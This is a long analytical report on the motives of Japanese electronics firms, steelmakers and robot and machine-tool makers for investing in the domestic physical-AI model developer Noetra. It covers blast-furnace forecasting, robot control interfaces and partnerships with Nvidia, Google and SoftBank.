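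Nissan may also be able to use Noetra's work indirectly. Nissan and Honda have agreed to use the same main computers, operating system and vehicle control software in their next generation of cars from fiscal 2029. The agreement does not cover driving AI. But if Honda managed to run a small version of Noetra's model on those computers, Nissan could probably do the same with little extra engineering.

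### Sony's image sensors

Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, said the company would apply what it learned from the joint development to entertainment and to semiconductors, which he called critical to physical AI. In April, SiliconANGLE had instead linked Sony's involvement to robotics and gaming hardware.

The mention of semiconductors fits Sony's existing business. The company is the world's largest maker of image sensors, the chips that turn light into a digital picture in phones, cars and industrial cameras. A robot arm that picks castings out of a bin needs at least one such sensor and usually several.

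Some sensors can also run AI themselves. In 2020 Sony introduced the IMX500, which has a small processor underneath the light-sensitive layer. A 12-megapixel camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 360 megabytes of data per second at one byte per pixel. If the sensor finds the casting, it only has to send a few numbers for the casting's position and angle. This saves power and time, and pictures of the factory don't have to leave the camera.

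The IMX500 has about eight megabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would be more than 100,000 times too large. Sony could instead use Noetra's omni-modal model to label thousands of pictures of castings, then use the labelled pictures to train a tiny model that runs on the sensor.

Totoki, however, referred to knowledge gained through development, not the finished model. Sony tunes most of its sensors for pictures that people like. A robot may do better with less glare, a wider range of brightness or a more exact record of when each picture was taken. Engineers could find out which properties are worth paying for by lowering the resolution or adding blur and measuring how often the robot fails. If Sony learned this before its competitors, it could design better sensors for robots anywhere in the world.

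It would need that world market. If each of the 10 million robots the government wants by 2040 had four cameras, they would need 40 million sensors, fewer than phone makers use in two weeks.

Sony's robotics research could benefit from the later stages of Noetra's plan. Its GT Sophy program beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training in the game, which supplied exact positions and speeds. A physical robot has to estimate these from its sensors. A good world model could help with that and also simulate an environment for training. Sony's robot dog, aibo, might make better use of speech and images, but only if the model is small enough to run on the robot or the robot has a reliable connection to a server.

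The part of FRONTia most relevant to entertainment is AIST's research on images and video that obey physics. Games and films need convincing collisions, smoke and cloth, just as robot simulators do. But Sony runs its PlayStation business from California, so it would face the same question as Honda about using the weights outside Japan.

### NEC's plan to sell specialised models

NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, described the company as one of the few in Japan that can do everything from building a foundation model from scratch to installing and running the finished system. NEC will contribute to Noetra's models and then use them to develop its own specialised models faster, including those for physical AI. Morita also gave economic security as a reason for Japan to have its own models. The April reports named NEC and SoftBank as the lead developers.

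NEC already sells its own language models, called cotomi, but much of its business is building and maintaining computer systems for companies and public bodies. If a factory wanted to find cracks in its flanges, NEC could fine-tune Noetra's omni-modal model on the factory's inspection images and distil it into a version that fits on a server beside the production line. NEC would then connect the model to the software that handles orders and keep it up to date. The factory would pay NEC for this work even if the original weights were free.

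This explains why NEC might help build a model its competitors can also use. Training a large model is expensive, and every customer's project needs one as a starting point. If the state pays for it, NEC can spend more on the part it charges for. But Fujitsu and Hitachi could also offer customers a system based on the same weights. NEC's remaining advantage would be its engineers, who would know from working on the model what it handles badly and how best to adapt it.

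NEC would also benefit earlier than the other manufacturers among the core members, because it can sell services based on the text-only reasoning model that comes first, while Honda's cars and Sony's sensors need the omni-modal model. But NEC is not relying only on Noetra. According to Asia Times, NEC and Fujitsu have invested in Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer whose Fugu service combines language models from several suppliers. Sakana AI has also invested in Noetra.

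### Hitachi, Fujitsu and the other electronics makers

Only the four core members gave their reasons in the launch release. Among the other large electronics companies, Hitachi and Fujitsu have published the clearest plans for physical AI, and both plans involve Nvidia.

Hitachi is working with Nvidia on a system that integrates and controls entire factories and power plants, according to Jiji Press' *Nvidia to Expand Collaboration with Japanese Companies*. A system like this has to coordinate machines as well as run each of them. If the tool in one lathe wears out early, the system might send castings to another lathe, postpone a delivery and order a new tool. Noetra's reasoning model could help plan these responses, and its world model might later predict how each one would affect the rest of the plant.

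Fujitsu is considering businesses in factories, shops and logistics with Nvidia and the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki. It also has a research centre with Carnegie Mellon University in the United States that studies how robots can understand the spaces around them and imitate people. Electronics Media's *Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University launch joint center for Physical AI* reports that Fujitsu will start adding the centre's results to its own AI platform in fiscal 2026. Two of the five research directors on AIST's side of FRONTia also work at Carnegie Mellon, so Fujitsu and the state project both draw on the same university.

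Neither plan requires Noetra's model, and both should produce results before the model's omni-modal version is ready. The plans show that Hitachi and Fujitsu want to sell physical AI, but they are weak evidence that the two companies expect to build it on Noetra's model.

There is little evidence of why Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Toshiba, Murata and Sharp joined, besides what they make. Mitsubishi Electric and Omron have the most obvious use for the model because they sell controllers, sensors and robots to factories. Murata makes electronic components, so it could profit if more robots are built, even without using Noetra's model.

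### Four possible motives

The size of a company's stake would say a lot about why it invested, but the only published figure is still April's, of more than 10% for each core member. If that holds, the other 40 investors share less than 60%, or under 1.5% each on average. The companies could have had any of four motives, or several at once:

| Motive | Evidence so far | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
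| Early access to the models | None in the published terms | An investor tests or sells a version before other companies can get the weights |
| Influence over the design | Core members and investors lend engineers to Noetra | Noetra chooses training data or tests that suit an investor's products |
| A hedge against foreign suppliers | Noetra's president warns of foreign restrictions | An investor keeps a version ready to replace a foreign model |
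| A favour to the government | A long and very mixed list of investors | Small stakes of similar size, with no engineers or data |

Influence is the most convincing motive for the core members. Under Japanese company law, major decisions such as changing a company's articles need two thirds of the votes. Assuming ordinary voting shares, four shareholders with just over 10% each could block such a decision together, but not alone. Engineers on loan probably have more influence, because they help decide which images the model learns from and which mistakes to fix first. Knowing how many people each investor has sent, and to which department, would be more informative than knowing its shareholding.

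Early access would be worth most to companies that compete directly with each other, such as NEC and Fujitsu. If they got the weights six months before anyone else, they could win a few large contracts. But NEDO wants the model to benefit a wide range of Japanese businesses, and a long head start for the investors would be hard to reconcile with that.

Joining Noetra could also be a hedge against losing access to foreign AI. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warned in Asia Times that a production line controlled by foreign AI could stop if laws or international relations changed. This is a real danger with models that run on a foreign company's servers, but a much smaller one with foreign models whose weights a factory has already downloaded. Those would keep running, though the factory might not get the next version. Tamba also said in *Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan,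 CEO says* that companies using Noetra's model would be able to manage their data themselves, but they can do that with downloaded foreign models as well.

The investors are keeping their foreign ties. Sony, NEC, SoftBank, Hitachi and Fujitsu all intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, according to Evertiq. Honda is not on that list, but it gets driving software and chip technology from American startups. Noetra itself will depend on Nvidia's chips, and IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the result "a sovereignty built on dependence". These ties are consistent with hedging, in which a company keeps its old supplier while paying for an alternative, but not with a plan to replace foreign AI altogether.

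No published evidence shows that officials pressed any of these companies to invest. But NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba all sell to the government or to heavily regulated industries such as electricity, so goodwill alone could make a small stake worth buying. A company that invested mainly for goodwill would probably send Noetra no engineers and keep building its products on other models. The first real evidence of the companies' motives could come in 2027, when the investors may have a reasoning model to try and will have to decide whether to use it.

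## Why the steelmakers joined

Of the three steelmakers in Noetra, only Kobe Steel appears to have explained why it invested. When it announced its investment on 22 July 2026, it said it wanted to support the secure use of sensitive data on systems developed and run in Japan, and expected physical AI to make its plants and equipment more efficient, according to SteelRadar's *Kobe Steel Invests in Japan's Domestic Multimodal AI Project*. The press had named Kobe Steel and Nippon Steel as investors in April, and JFE Steel joined the list in July. The best clues to what Nippon Steel and JFE Steel want are the AI systems they already run and the jobs they haven't managed to automate.

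### The work in a steel plant

A blast furnace uses coke (baked coal) to remove the oxygen from iron ore. A converter then burns off most of the carbon in the molten iron to make steel, which a casting machine cools until solid and rolling mills press into plate or sheet. Temperatures can reach 2,000 °C in ironmaking, 1,600 °C in steelmaking and 1,200 °C in rolling, where the steel can move at 20 metres per second, according to *鉄鋼業におけるデジタル戦略*, slides from January 2026 by the JFE researcher 飯塚 (2026).

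These steps run at very different speeds. A blast furnace responds over hours, while four metres of steel can pass through a rolling mill in the 200 milliseconds that a robot control model might need for one movement. Mills therefore depend on fast conventional controllers.

Cranes carry finished coils and ladles of molten steel. A ladle can hold 300 tonnes, so no steelmaker would let an AI model move one without a set procedure. Moving coils is less dangerous, and the plant's software usually tracks where each coil is, so the harder problem is choosing the order in which to move them, which suits mathematical optimisation. The contents of Nippon Steel's *DXで進化する鉄づくり* (2024) include two optimisation systems, one for scheduling steel production and one for assigning raw materials to ships.

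People still do many other jobs by hand, often in heat and dust. They clean up spilled material, grind flaws off pipes, inspect and repair equipment, and work beside the opening where the iron flows out. 飯塚 writes that JFE buys existing robots when they are good enough and otherwise develops its own, but that irregular tasks and autonomous movement remain difficult. Picking loose castings out of a bin is more like these jobs than like running a furnace.

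### Forecasting the heat of a blast furnace

A large blast furnace makes about 10,000 tonnes of iron a day, or seven tonnes a minute. Ore and coke enter at the top in layers and sink slowly. Hot air blown in near the bottom burns the coke, and the resulting gas rises through the layers, heating the ore and removing its oxygen.

The operators want the iron to come out at around 1,500 °C. A furnace that runs too hot wastes coke, but if it gets too cold, iron and slag can solidify inside and stop production for weeks. The operators can't look inside or measure the temperature there directly, so they rely on pressure gauges along the wall, the temperature and composition of the gas at the top, the heat carried away by the cooling water, and the temperature of the iron as it flows out. The iron's temperature is the most direct reading, but it reflects conditions several hours earlier.

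The operators have several ways to make the furnace hotter, all of them slow:

| Adjustment | Effect | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Less steam in the hot air | More heat, because steam absorbs heat when it reacts with coke | An hour or two |
| More powdered coal, blown in near the bottom | Often slightly less heat at first, then more | Several hours |
| More coke in the layers at the top | More heat once the new layers have sunk | Six to eight hours |

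Suppose the iron comes out at 1,480 °C at eight in the morning, and the operator adds coal. At ten it is down to 1,475 °C, so the operator adds more. By mid-afternoon both increases have taken effect, and the iron is at 1,530 °C. Experienced operators know they have to wait, but they can't be sure at ten whether the first increase was enough.

JFE's system forecasts the iron's temperature up to 12 hours ahead and controls it automatically. It starts with a physical model, which divides the furnace into small cells and calculates how solids and gas move through them and react, and how heat spreads. The model conserves heat and mass, so it can't predict a hotter furnace without a source for the extra heat.

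The model also needs values that nobody can measure, such as how readily today's ore reacts. The computer estimates them by comparing the model with the sensor readings:

error(θ) = Σ (measured value − value calculated with θ)², over the last 72 hours

θ stands for the unknown values, and the computer searches for values that make the error small. It repeats this every 15 minutes with a new 72-hour window. JFE combines the result with a convolutional neural network, a type of model best known for image recognition, presumably to correct errors left by the physical model.

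The last step is model predictive control. The computer tries different adjustments in the model, chooses the one that should keep the iron closest to its target temperature, and repeats the process when new readings arrive. In the example, a good forecast at ten o'clock would have shown that the first increase in coal was enough.

This is much the same method as planning with a world model, except that JFE's engineers wrote most of the model as equations instead of training it on video. A furnace also allows far more time. Fifteen minutes is 4,500 times as long as 200 milliseconds, so even a trillion-parameter model that took a minute to answer would be fast enough.

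The shortage of data is a bigger problem. If each adjustment takes eight hours to show its full effect, one furnace provides about 1,100 separate examples a year. A robot arm that attempts one casting per minute produces as many in less than a day. Engineers can also let the arm drop castings in a test cell to collect examples of failure, but no steelmaker will let a furnace freeze to collect training data. Physical equations partly make up for the shortage because the model doesn't have to learn the conservation of heat from examples.

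### Warnings from the pressure gauges

JFE's second furnace system detects problems with the gas flow. When gas breaks through the layers in one place instead of rising evenly, it can disrupt the whole furnace. Operators used to watch pressure differences between heights, but these did not give them enough warning, and there were too many gauges to watch constantly.

The newer system uses principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901, to learn how the gauges normally move together. It then calculates how far the current readings depart from that pattern:

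Q = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the reading of gauge i and x̂ᵢ is the reading that fits the normal pattern best. If the operator blows in more air and all the pressures rise together, Q stays small. If one rises while its neighbours fall, Q increases, even if each reading looks normal by itself. In the example that 飯塚 gives, this provided a warning three hours before the trouble.

JFE has installed its furnace systems on all its blast furnaces and reports that dangerous cooling no longer occurs. The savings are hard to estimate because 飯塚 does not give the earlier number of cases or the reduction in coke use.

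### What already works, and what a general model could add

The other two steelmakers also use AI in ironmaking, but have published less about how well it works. Nippon Steel has publicized digital twins for process control, but apparently no forecasting result that outsiders could compare with JFE's. Kobe Steel's *DX Report 2025* (2025) describes a system that predicts and controls the temperature and gas flow in its furnaces, but doesn't give the system's accuracy.

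The table covers systems from JFE and Kobe Steel. The last column is an estimate because neither company has said where it would use Noetra's model.

| System | Reported result | What a general model could add |
|---|---|---|
| JFE, furnace temperature | 12-hour forecast; in use on all furnaces | Little |
| JFE, furnace gas flow | Warning three hours ahead | Little |
| JFE, surface hardness of steel plate | Checks the whole surface instead of a few points | Little |
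| JFE, pipe-grinding robot | About 60% less working time | Help with unusual shapes and flaws |
| Kobe Steel, crane for waste incinerators | Runs all day without an operator | Recognition of unfamiliar objects |
| Kobe Steel, difficult welding jobs | Automated, but no figures | Help with new joints and materials |
| Kobe Steel, remotely operated construction machines | Tested at a landslide site, but no figures | A base for models that take over some of the work |
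| Kobe Steel, search through safety reports | Covers more than 1,000 reports | A direct replacement for the current foreign model |

A model trained on millions of web pages would add little to JFE's hardness test, which already works well with a small model. A sensor magnetises the steel plate and measures its response. A classifier and a few regression equations then convert that response into a hardness value. In one published example the estimate was 309 on the Vickers scale and the true value was 303, and in another both were 221. JFE can therefore guarantee the hardness of the plate's whole surface for undersea gas pipelines, where a single hard spot can crack.

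The pipe-grinding robot works without a vision-language-action model. It measures the pipe's shape in three dimensions, finds the flaw, calculates its own path and controls how hard and how fast it grinds, so nobody has to teach it each new pipe. This works because a pipe has a simple shape and the task is always the same. A robot that has to clear spilled ore from around a cable would need to recognise the cable and avoid pulling on it, and a general model could help with both.

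A person in an office operates Kobe Steel's K-DIVE excavators through screens and controls, and the system stores operating data in the cloud. Robot developers also use remote control to collect training data, so Kobe Steel could have a valuable dataset for digging and lifting if it keeps the video along with the control inputs. It has not announced a plan to use the data to train robots.

General image recognition could also be useful for inspection, but Kobe Steel is already working on this with another company. On 19 August, four weeks after announcing its investment in Noetra, it announced a capital and business alliance with Sensyn Robotics, a Tokyo startup that makes inspection software using AI and drones, according to Kobe Shimbun's *神鋼、ソフト開発新興企業と資本業務提携* (2026). The alliance is meant to reduce the labour needed for inspections at Kobe Steel's Japanese plants.

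Nippon Steel's plants have a separate control server for each major piece of equipment, so every update takes a lot of work. The company's project summary for NEDO describes moving the control functions of several steelworks to data centres with graphics processors and cloud-type controllers. Nippon Steel could then install a new system at all its sites much faster, but it also needs backup connections and software that can run around the clock. The summary does not mention Noetra, but the data centres could make large models easier to use, because Nippon Steel could run one close to its control systems without sending any data to an outside cloud.

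Nippon Steel also had an earlier connection to the people now building Noetra's model. In the opening conversation of its 2024 magazine, Nippon Steel vice president Kazuhisa Fukuda and Toru Nishikawa, then head of Preferred Networks, discussed combining software and hardware to solve problems in the physical world.

### Retiring operators, emissions and Chinese steel

Skilled workers are retiring across the industry. 飯塚 lists the shrinking workforce and the change of generations among furnace operators as reasons for JFE's forecasting system, which does some of what operators used to do from experience. Kobe Steel gives similar reasons for automating welding and crankshaft inspection. It has also built a simulator of its plate mill in Kakogawa, which let operators practise before the company replaced the mill's main rolling stand in January 2024.

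Safety is often another reason to use robots. Automated grinding keeps people away from sparks and heavy pipes, and a remotely operated excavator keeps its driver away from landslides. A robot could be worth having for such jobs even if it worked no faster than a person.

Cutting emissions makes furnace control harder. Coke produces much of a steelworks' carbon dioxide, but it also keeps the layers in the furnace loose enough for gas to pass through, so the gas flow becomes less stable when operators use less of it. JFE wants to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 30% by fiscal 2030, and better forecasts let its operators use less coke at lower risk. Kobe Steel combines its furnace AI with reduced iron, which has lost most of its oxygen before it enters the furnace.

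The larger cuts will come from replacing blast furnaces. JFE plans to reduce its blast furnaces from seven to five and build a large electric furnace. Nippon Steel will spend ¥868.7 billion on three new or rebuilt electric furnaces, with up to ¥251.4 billion from the state, according to its *高炉プロセスから電炉プロセスへの転換投資を決定* (2025). All three should be running by March 2030, a year before Noetra's final model is due. An electric furnace melts scrap in batches, often in about an hour, so it needs a different control model from a blast furnace. Blast furnace control is therefore a weaker reason to invest in Noetra for the long term than work that both kinds of plant need, such as maintenance and inspection.

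Competition from China adds to the pressure on costs. Chinese steel production has soared since 2000, and 飯塚 concludes that JFE can no longer win on scale. Japan's domestic demand for steel in construction and manufacturing has also fallen, from 76 million tonnes in 1990 to 35 million in 2021, according to Nippon Steel's *日本鉄鋼業の成長戦略とＧＸ転換投資およびそれを支える取組の重要性* (2026). The industry has partly made up for this with exports, which expose it more directly to Chinese competitors.

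Those competitors are using AI too. Nanjing Iron & Steel (NISCO) and the technology company Huawei have introduced a steel model called YuanYe, and NISCO was using 25 AI agents by October 2026, according to *From Expertise to Intelligence* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz. NISCO puts the savings at more than 100 million yuan a year, about $15 million. It can make roughly ten million tonnes of steel a year, so the savings are around $1.50 per tonne, far too little to decide who wins an order. 飯塚 has a similar worry about JFE's efforts. He writes that rivals are doing the same things, so a company that does nothing will lose, but joining in may not be enough to win. He thinks JFE has a better chance with products that are hard to copy and with the knowledge it has built up over decades.

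### Keeping plant data in Japan

Kobe Steel's stated reason matches Nikkei's report in April. According to The Decoder's summary, as AI handles more sensitive information, such as the operating status of industrial facilities, Japanese companies increasingly worry that training data will end up on foreign servers. A steelmaker's operating data could show how much coke it needs per tonne, how often a furnace has trouble and when a production line will be down. Knowing about upcoming downtime would be very useful to a large customer negotiating prices.

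The worry doesn't apply equally to every system. JFE developed its furnace model itself and can run it without a foreign language model, so Noetra would add little protection there. Kobe Steel's safety search, which finds similar past accidents and suggests causes and countermeasures, does use an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Kobe Steel wants to add images and sound, which Noetra's omni-modal model is meant to handle. Switching to Noetra's model would be easier than rebuilding a furnace controller, and Kobe Steel could run it on its own computers.

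But Kobe Steel's concern about foreign suppliers has limits. K-DIVE runs on Microsoft's cloud, and the company presents that partnership as an achievement. It probably wants a domestic option for its most sensitive data rather than a complete break with American technology.

The unsettled rules on using Noetra's weights abroad matter most to Nippon Steel. It now owns U.S. Steel and aims for worldwide capacity of 100 million tonnes a year, according to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). If the weights have to stay in Japan, its American plants will need a different model, and the company will have to maintain two versions of every system it builds on the weights.

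### Does a furnace need a general model?

There are strong reasons not to use Noetra's model to run a furnace. JFE's physical model already works, conserves heat and mass, and lets engineers check which assumption caused a bad forecast. A general model would have to learn the same behaviour from few examples, and training on web data would help little because steelmakers publish little of their operating data.

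Kobe Steel's announcement, as reported by SteelRadar, lists sensor data among the inputs the model should process. Pressure readings matter more than images for a furnace, but Noetra's omni-modal model is not meant to take sensor data. The July launch release that Honda published includes no commitment that even the final version will accept readings from a hundred pressure gauges.

The general model could work alongside the physical one. Suppose a worker writes in the shift log that the coke from one storage yard is wet after a night of rain. Drying it will use up heat, so the iron may come out too cold later in the day. JFE's equations can account for moisture, but they can't use a written note. A general model could find the note, request a measurement and pass the result to the furnace model. It could also explain the forecast to a new operator, or compare the current readings with written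 reports of similar trouble ten years ago. 飯塚 says better use of this accumulated knowledge is one of the main things he hopes for from data science.

NISCO built its YuanYe system this way. The company contrasts YuanYe with a single general-purpose model and combines several AI models with metallurgical ones, but it also uses Huawei's Pangu family of foundation models. Japanese steelmakers could also build on a foreign foundation model. NEDO wants Noetra to provide a domestic alternative, and a steelmaker that cares about where its data go has some reason to help pay for it.

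JFE could test the idea without giving the general model any control. It could run its forecast twice for the same furnace, with and without information that the general model has taken from shift logs and camera images, and compare the errors 12 hours later. A few months should be enough to reveal a large improvement in ordinary forecasts. It would take much longer to learn whether the added information prevents serious trouble, because JFE reports that dangerous cooling no longer occurs in its furnaces.

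## Why makers of robots and machine tools joined

The steelmakers would use Noetra's model in their own plants, while Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries would mostly use it in the robots they sell. DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak could use it in their machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Noetra needs these six companies more than it needs most of its other investors, because outside software can control a machine only in the ways the maker's controller allows.

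### How much of the robot market Japan has

Stan writes that Japan controls close to 70% of the world market for industrial robots, but that figure is almost certainly out of date. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, put Japan's share of world production at 45% in 2020. It reported that China installed 54% of the world's 542,000 new robots in 2024, and that Chinese makers supplied 57% of the robots installed in China. Those sales were therefore about 31% of the world total. The other 69% includes sales by large European makers such as ABB and Kuka, so Japan's share is now probably below 45%.

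Fanuc also makes numerical controls (the controllers of machine tools) for many other companies. Okuma develops its own controls, while DMG Mori buys them from suppliers including Siemens and Fanuc. DMG Mori would therefore need its suppliers' help to connect an AI model closely to its machines.

### From a program to a motor

A robot's task program is a list of instructions, such as "move to point 12 at 500 mm per second, close the gripper, wait for the lathe door". Each maker has its own programming language, so a Fanuc program won't run on a Yaskawa robot.

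The path planner turns "move to point 12" into a series of positions a few milliseconds apart. It calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at each position, and speeds the arm up and slows it down within the limits of every joint. At 500 mm per second and one position every 8 milliseconds, the positions are 4 mm apart.

The last stage is a fast control loop. It compares the target angle of each joint with the angle that a sensor on the motor measures. In its simplest form:

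speed command = K × (target angle − measured angle)

Faster loops convert the speed command into motor current thousands of times a second. If K is 40 per second, a joint turning at 60 degrees per second trails its target by 1.5 degrees, or 26 mm at the end of a one-metre arm. Makers remove most of this lag by calculating in advance the torque each joint will need, given the weight of the arm, the friction in the gears and how far the gears flex. Much of a maker's expertise is in these calculations, which makers have little reason to publish.

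A lathe works in much the same way. Its program specifies the tool's path, the feed rate and the spindle speed, and its controller plans the movement and runs the motors. The tolerances are much tighter, often a hundredth of a millimetre or less.

### Where outside software can connect

An outside model could connect at four levels:

| Level | What the model sends | How often | What the maker must open |
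|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The program to run next | Every few seconds or minutes | A way to start programs and read their status |
| Target | A position for the gripper | Once per movement | Movement commands from outside, and error messages in return |
| Stream | Joint angles | Often 100 or more per second | A fast interface with reliable timing, and the measured angles in return |
| Motor | Torque or current | 1,000 or more per second | The control loop itself |

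Noetra's text-only reasoning model could work at the task level. The omni-modal model might also suggest a target from a camera image, though probably not very precisely without fine-tuning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) would normally send a stream of joint angles.

A stream is harder for the maker to support. If a VLA outputs 50 positions per second and the controller needs 125, software has to fill in the positions between. If a message arrives late, the controller has to estimate the next position or brake. The maker also has to decide whether its warranty covers a gearbox that somebody else's model has worn out. At the motor level, one bad value could damage the robot, so makers of factory robots have good reason to keep that level closed.

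The upper levels are already fairly open. Fanuc supports the Python programming language, fast interfaces for external control, and connections to the simple computers that coordinate a production line, according to Engineering Update's *FANUC accelerates Physical AI with Google collaboration*. Its robots also support ROS 2, free software that lets programs communicate with robots from different makers in a common format. Yaskawa is improving its support for ROS 2, according to a July announcement by Fujitsu (2026). A developer can therefore control a Fanuc robot with its own model today, whether or not Fanuc invests in the developer.

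Openness also has a cost. Fujitsu warns that connecting robots to more equipment raises the risk of cyberattacks, shutdowns and leaks of confidential information.

### Loading different castings into a lathe

Suppose a small factory machines 30 kinds of flange in batches of 50, and the castings arrive loose in a bin. The work could be divided like this:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choose the next job from the work orders | General model, such as Noetra's |
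| Pick a casting and a way to grip it | Robot control model |
| Lift it out of the bin | Robot control model sends positions; the robot's controller enforces limits and runs the motors |
| Measure how the casting sits in the gripper | Conventional vision software |
| Open the door and the chuck, the clamp that holds the part | Lathe's controller |
| Press the casting against the stop in the chuck | Robot's controller, with a force sensor |
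| Clamp, close the door and cut | Lathe's controller, with an existing program |
| Decide what to do if the flange fails inspection | General model suggests, a worker approves |

The robot has to measure the casting again after picking it up because even a good grip rarely holds it in exactly the right position. If a flange 100 mm across is tilted two degrees in the gripper, one edge is 3.5 mm higher than the other. The chuck might clamp it at that angle, and the lathe would then cut the whole part out of alignment. Correcting a known tilt takes only simple geometry, so the factory doesn't need a large model for it.

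Choosing the cutting program is riskier. A general model could match the casting to the right program by reading the work order, but if it chose the program for a small flange while a large one was in the chuck, the tool could hit solid metal at full speed. The lathe should check the part's size with a touch probe before it starts, and its controller would still prevent the spindle from turning while the door is open.

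A division like this could make robots worthwhile for much smaller batches. If teaching the robot a new part takes four hours and the robot then saves a worker one minute per casting, the factory has to machine more than 240 castings to save any time, so a batch of 50 isn't worthwhile. If a model cut the preparation to 20 minutes, the factory would save time from the 21st casting. These numbers are invented, but small factories with changing products do face this problem, and a great many of them might buy a first robot.

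### What the companies say about Noetra

Fanuc said in *Investment in Noetra Corp.* (24 July 2026) that it supports Noetra's vision and strategy and will use the investment to "further deepen our understanding" of physical AI, while continuing its own research. It did not say that it would use Noetra's model in a robot.

Mitsubishi Electric, which also makes factory controllers, said in *国産汎用 AI 基盤モデルの研究開発を行う Noetra へ出資* (2026) that it would use the project's results to speed up changes to its business model.

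The joint launch release that Honda published includes no statement from Yaskawa, Kawasaki or the three machine-tool makers. The best evidence of what the robot makers want is their current work with other partners.

### The agreements with Nvidia, Fujitsu and Google

Noetra's published terms don't require investors to use its model, and the robot makers are not waiting for it. On 15 July 2026, the day before Noetra's launch, Nvidia (2026) announced that 22 Japanese companies and organisations "intend to join" its Cosmos Coalition. The list includes all three robot makers but none of the three machine-tool makers. It also includes Honda's research subsidiary and Preferred Networks, which shorter lists in the press left out. The Next Web's *Nvidia signs up Japan’s robotics establishment for its open world models* notes that no company has disclosed a binding commitment or a payment.

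Nvidia also introduced Cosmos 3 Edge, a model with four billion parameters that can run on a small computer inside a robot and generate the robot's actions. Nvidia says developers can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day. So a robot maker can already get an open model for the stream level, which Noetra does not plan to supply.

The next day, Fujitsu announced that it was exploring a shared control platform with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, using Nvidia's technology. The platform would connect business software to robots of different makes. For example, a change in a shop's stock could start a robot in the warehouse. The executives expected a first phase in 2026 but did not commit to a joint venture or give a timetable for wider use, according to Quartz (2026).

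The robot makers' chiefs gave different reasons for taking part:

- Kenji Yamaguchi of Fanuc wants AI that factory workers of any skill level can use, and plans to combine Fanuc's robots with Fujitsu's language model, Takane.
- Masahiro Ogawa of Yaskawa wants to offer robots as open platforms and says the company needs more partners to do so.
- Yasuhiko Hashimoto of Kawasaki wants to sell hospitals a service that covers everything from admission to care after surgery.

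Fanuc's plan is the most awkward for Noetra. Takane would do much the same job as Noetra's reasoning model, and it already exists.

These partnerships started before Noetra. Yaskawa has worked with Nvidia since 2023, and every one of its MOTOMAN NEXT robots has an Nvidia graphics processor, according to Chiang's *Yaskawa eyes physical AI boom with JPY25 billion capex*. In March, Nvidia (2026) named Fanuc and Yaskawa among the companies building on its technology. In October, it said Fanuc, Yaskawa, ABB and Kuka were adding its simulation tools to their development work, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Four Robot Makers Are Adopting Its Simulation Tools* (2026).

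Fanuc is also working with Google. In May it showed a system that uses Google's Gemini model to interpret a worker's instructions, recognise objects and operate Fanuc robots. Engineering Update reports that Fanuc has shipped more than 1,000 robots for physical AI since December. That is a start, but it equals only about 0.2% of the robots installed worldwide in 2024.

Robot makers could still use Noetra's model alongside these others. Nvidia said in a separate announcement that Japanese developers will get Noetra's weights as well as Nvidia's own open models. Fanuc, for instance, might use Noetra's model to read Japanese work orders and an Nvidia model to move the arm. Noetra will have to win this work on quality, price or data security, because its investors have no duty to choose it.

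### SoftBank's two robot deals

SoftBank and Yaskawa provide the clearest example of a general model working with a robot maker's own model. On 1 December 2025, they announced a memorandum of understanding and an office robot. SoftBank's vision-language model uses information from cameras, sensors and the building's management system to generate a task, such as fetching a particular smartphone from a shelf. Yaskawa's vision-language-action model then turns the task into movements, according to SoftBank Corp. (2025).

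SoftBank's model runs on a computer at the edge of the mobile network, close enough to the robot to respond quickly. A short delay matters little at this level because the robot needs a new task only occasionally. The demonstration used a virtual building management system, so it did not show how the robot would handle a real building's records. Yaskawa Electric (2025) says it wants robots to work in more varied places and share them safely with people.

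Yaskawa let SoftBank decide what the robot should do but kept control of how it moves. Noetra could easily take over SoftBank's part because its planned omni-modal model would accept the same kinds of input. Yaskawa would still own the model that makes its robots useful.

SoftBank's other robot deal is less comfortable for Noetra's investors. In October 2025, SoftBank's parent company, SoftBank Group, agreed to buy the robot business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.375 billion. The purchase needed approval from the European Union, China and the United States, among others, and SoftBank Group expected to complete it in mid-to-late 2026 (SoftBank Group, *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business*, 2025). The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised the lenders on a $1.75 billion loan for the deal, calls ABB the world's second-largest maker of industrial robots, with more than 430,000 installed.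 The Next Web instead ranks Fanuc and Yaskawa as the top two.

On 4 November 2026, SoftBank Group received notice that China's foreign investment review office had prohibited it from buying ABB's robot business in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). As of 7 November, neither company had said what would happen to the rest of the purchase. SoftBank Group could try to buy the rest, but it would then have a much weaker position in China, which installs more than half of the world's new robots.

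If SoftBank Group completes its purchase of ABB's robotics business, it will own a direct competitor of Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki. The three might then hesitate to give Noetra detailed recordings of their robots, because SoftBank Group is the parent of Noetra's best-known founder, the telecommunications operator SoftBank Corp. SoftBank Corp. is a separate listed company, and no published evidence suggests that it would pass such data to ABB. Noetra could reassure the robot makers by publishing rules on who may see their data.

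### More robots, but perhaps less profit on each

A shared model could help manufacturers sell more robots by making them cheaper to install. Suppose an arm costs ¥4 million and the engineering to make it useful costs another ¥8 million. If a model cuts the engineering cost to ¥2 million, the buyer pays ¥6 million instead of ¥12 million, and more factories can afford one.

But the price of the arm then matters more. An equally good Chinese arm at ¥2 million would have saved the buyer a sixth of the total cost before the change, and now it saves a third. Switching also gets easier, because the factory no longer has hundreds of programs in Fanuc's or Yaskawa's language, or technicians who know only that language. A model that works equally well with any arm would remove one of the main reasons customers stay with their supplier.

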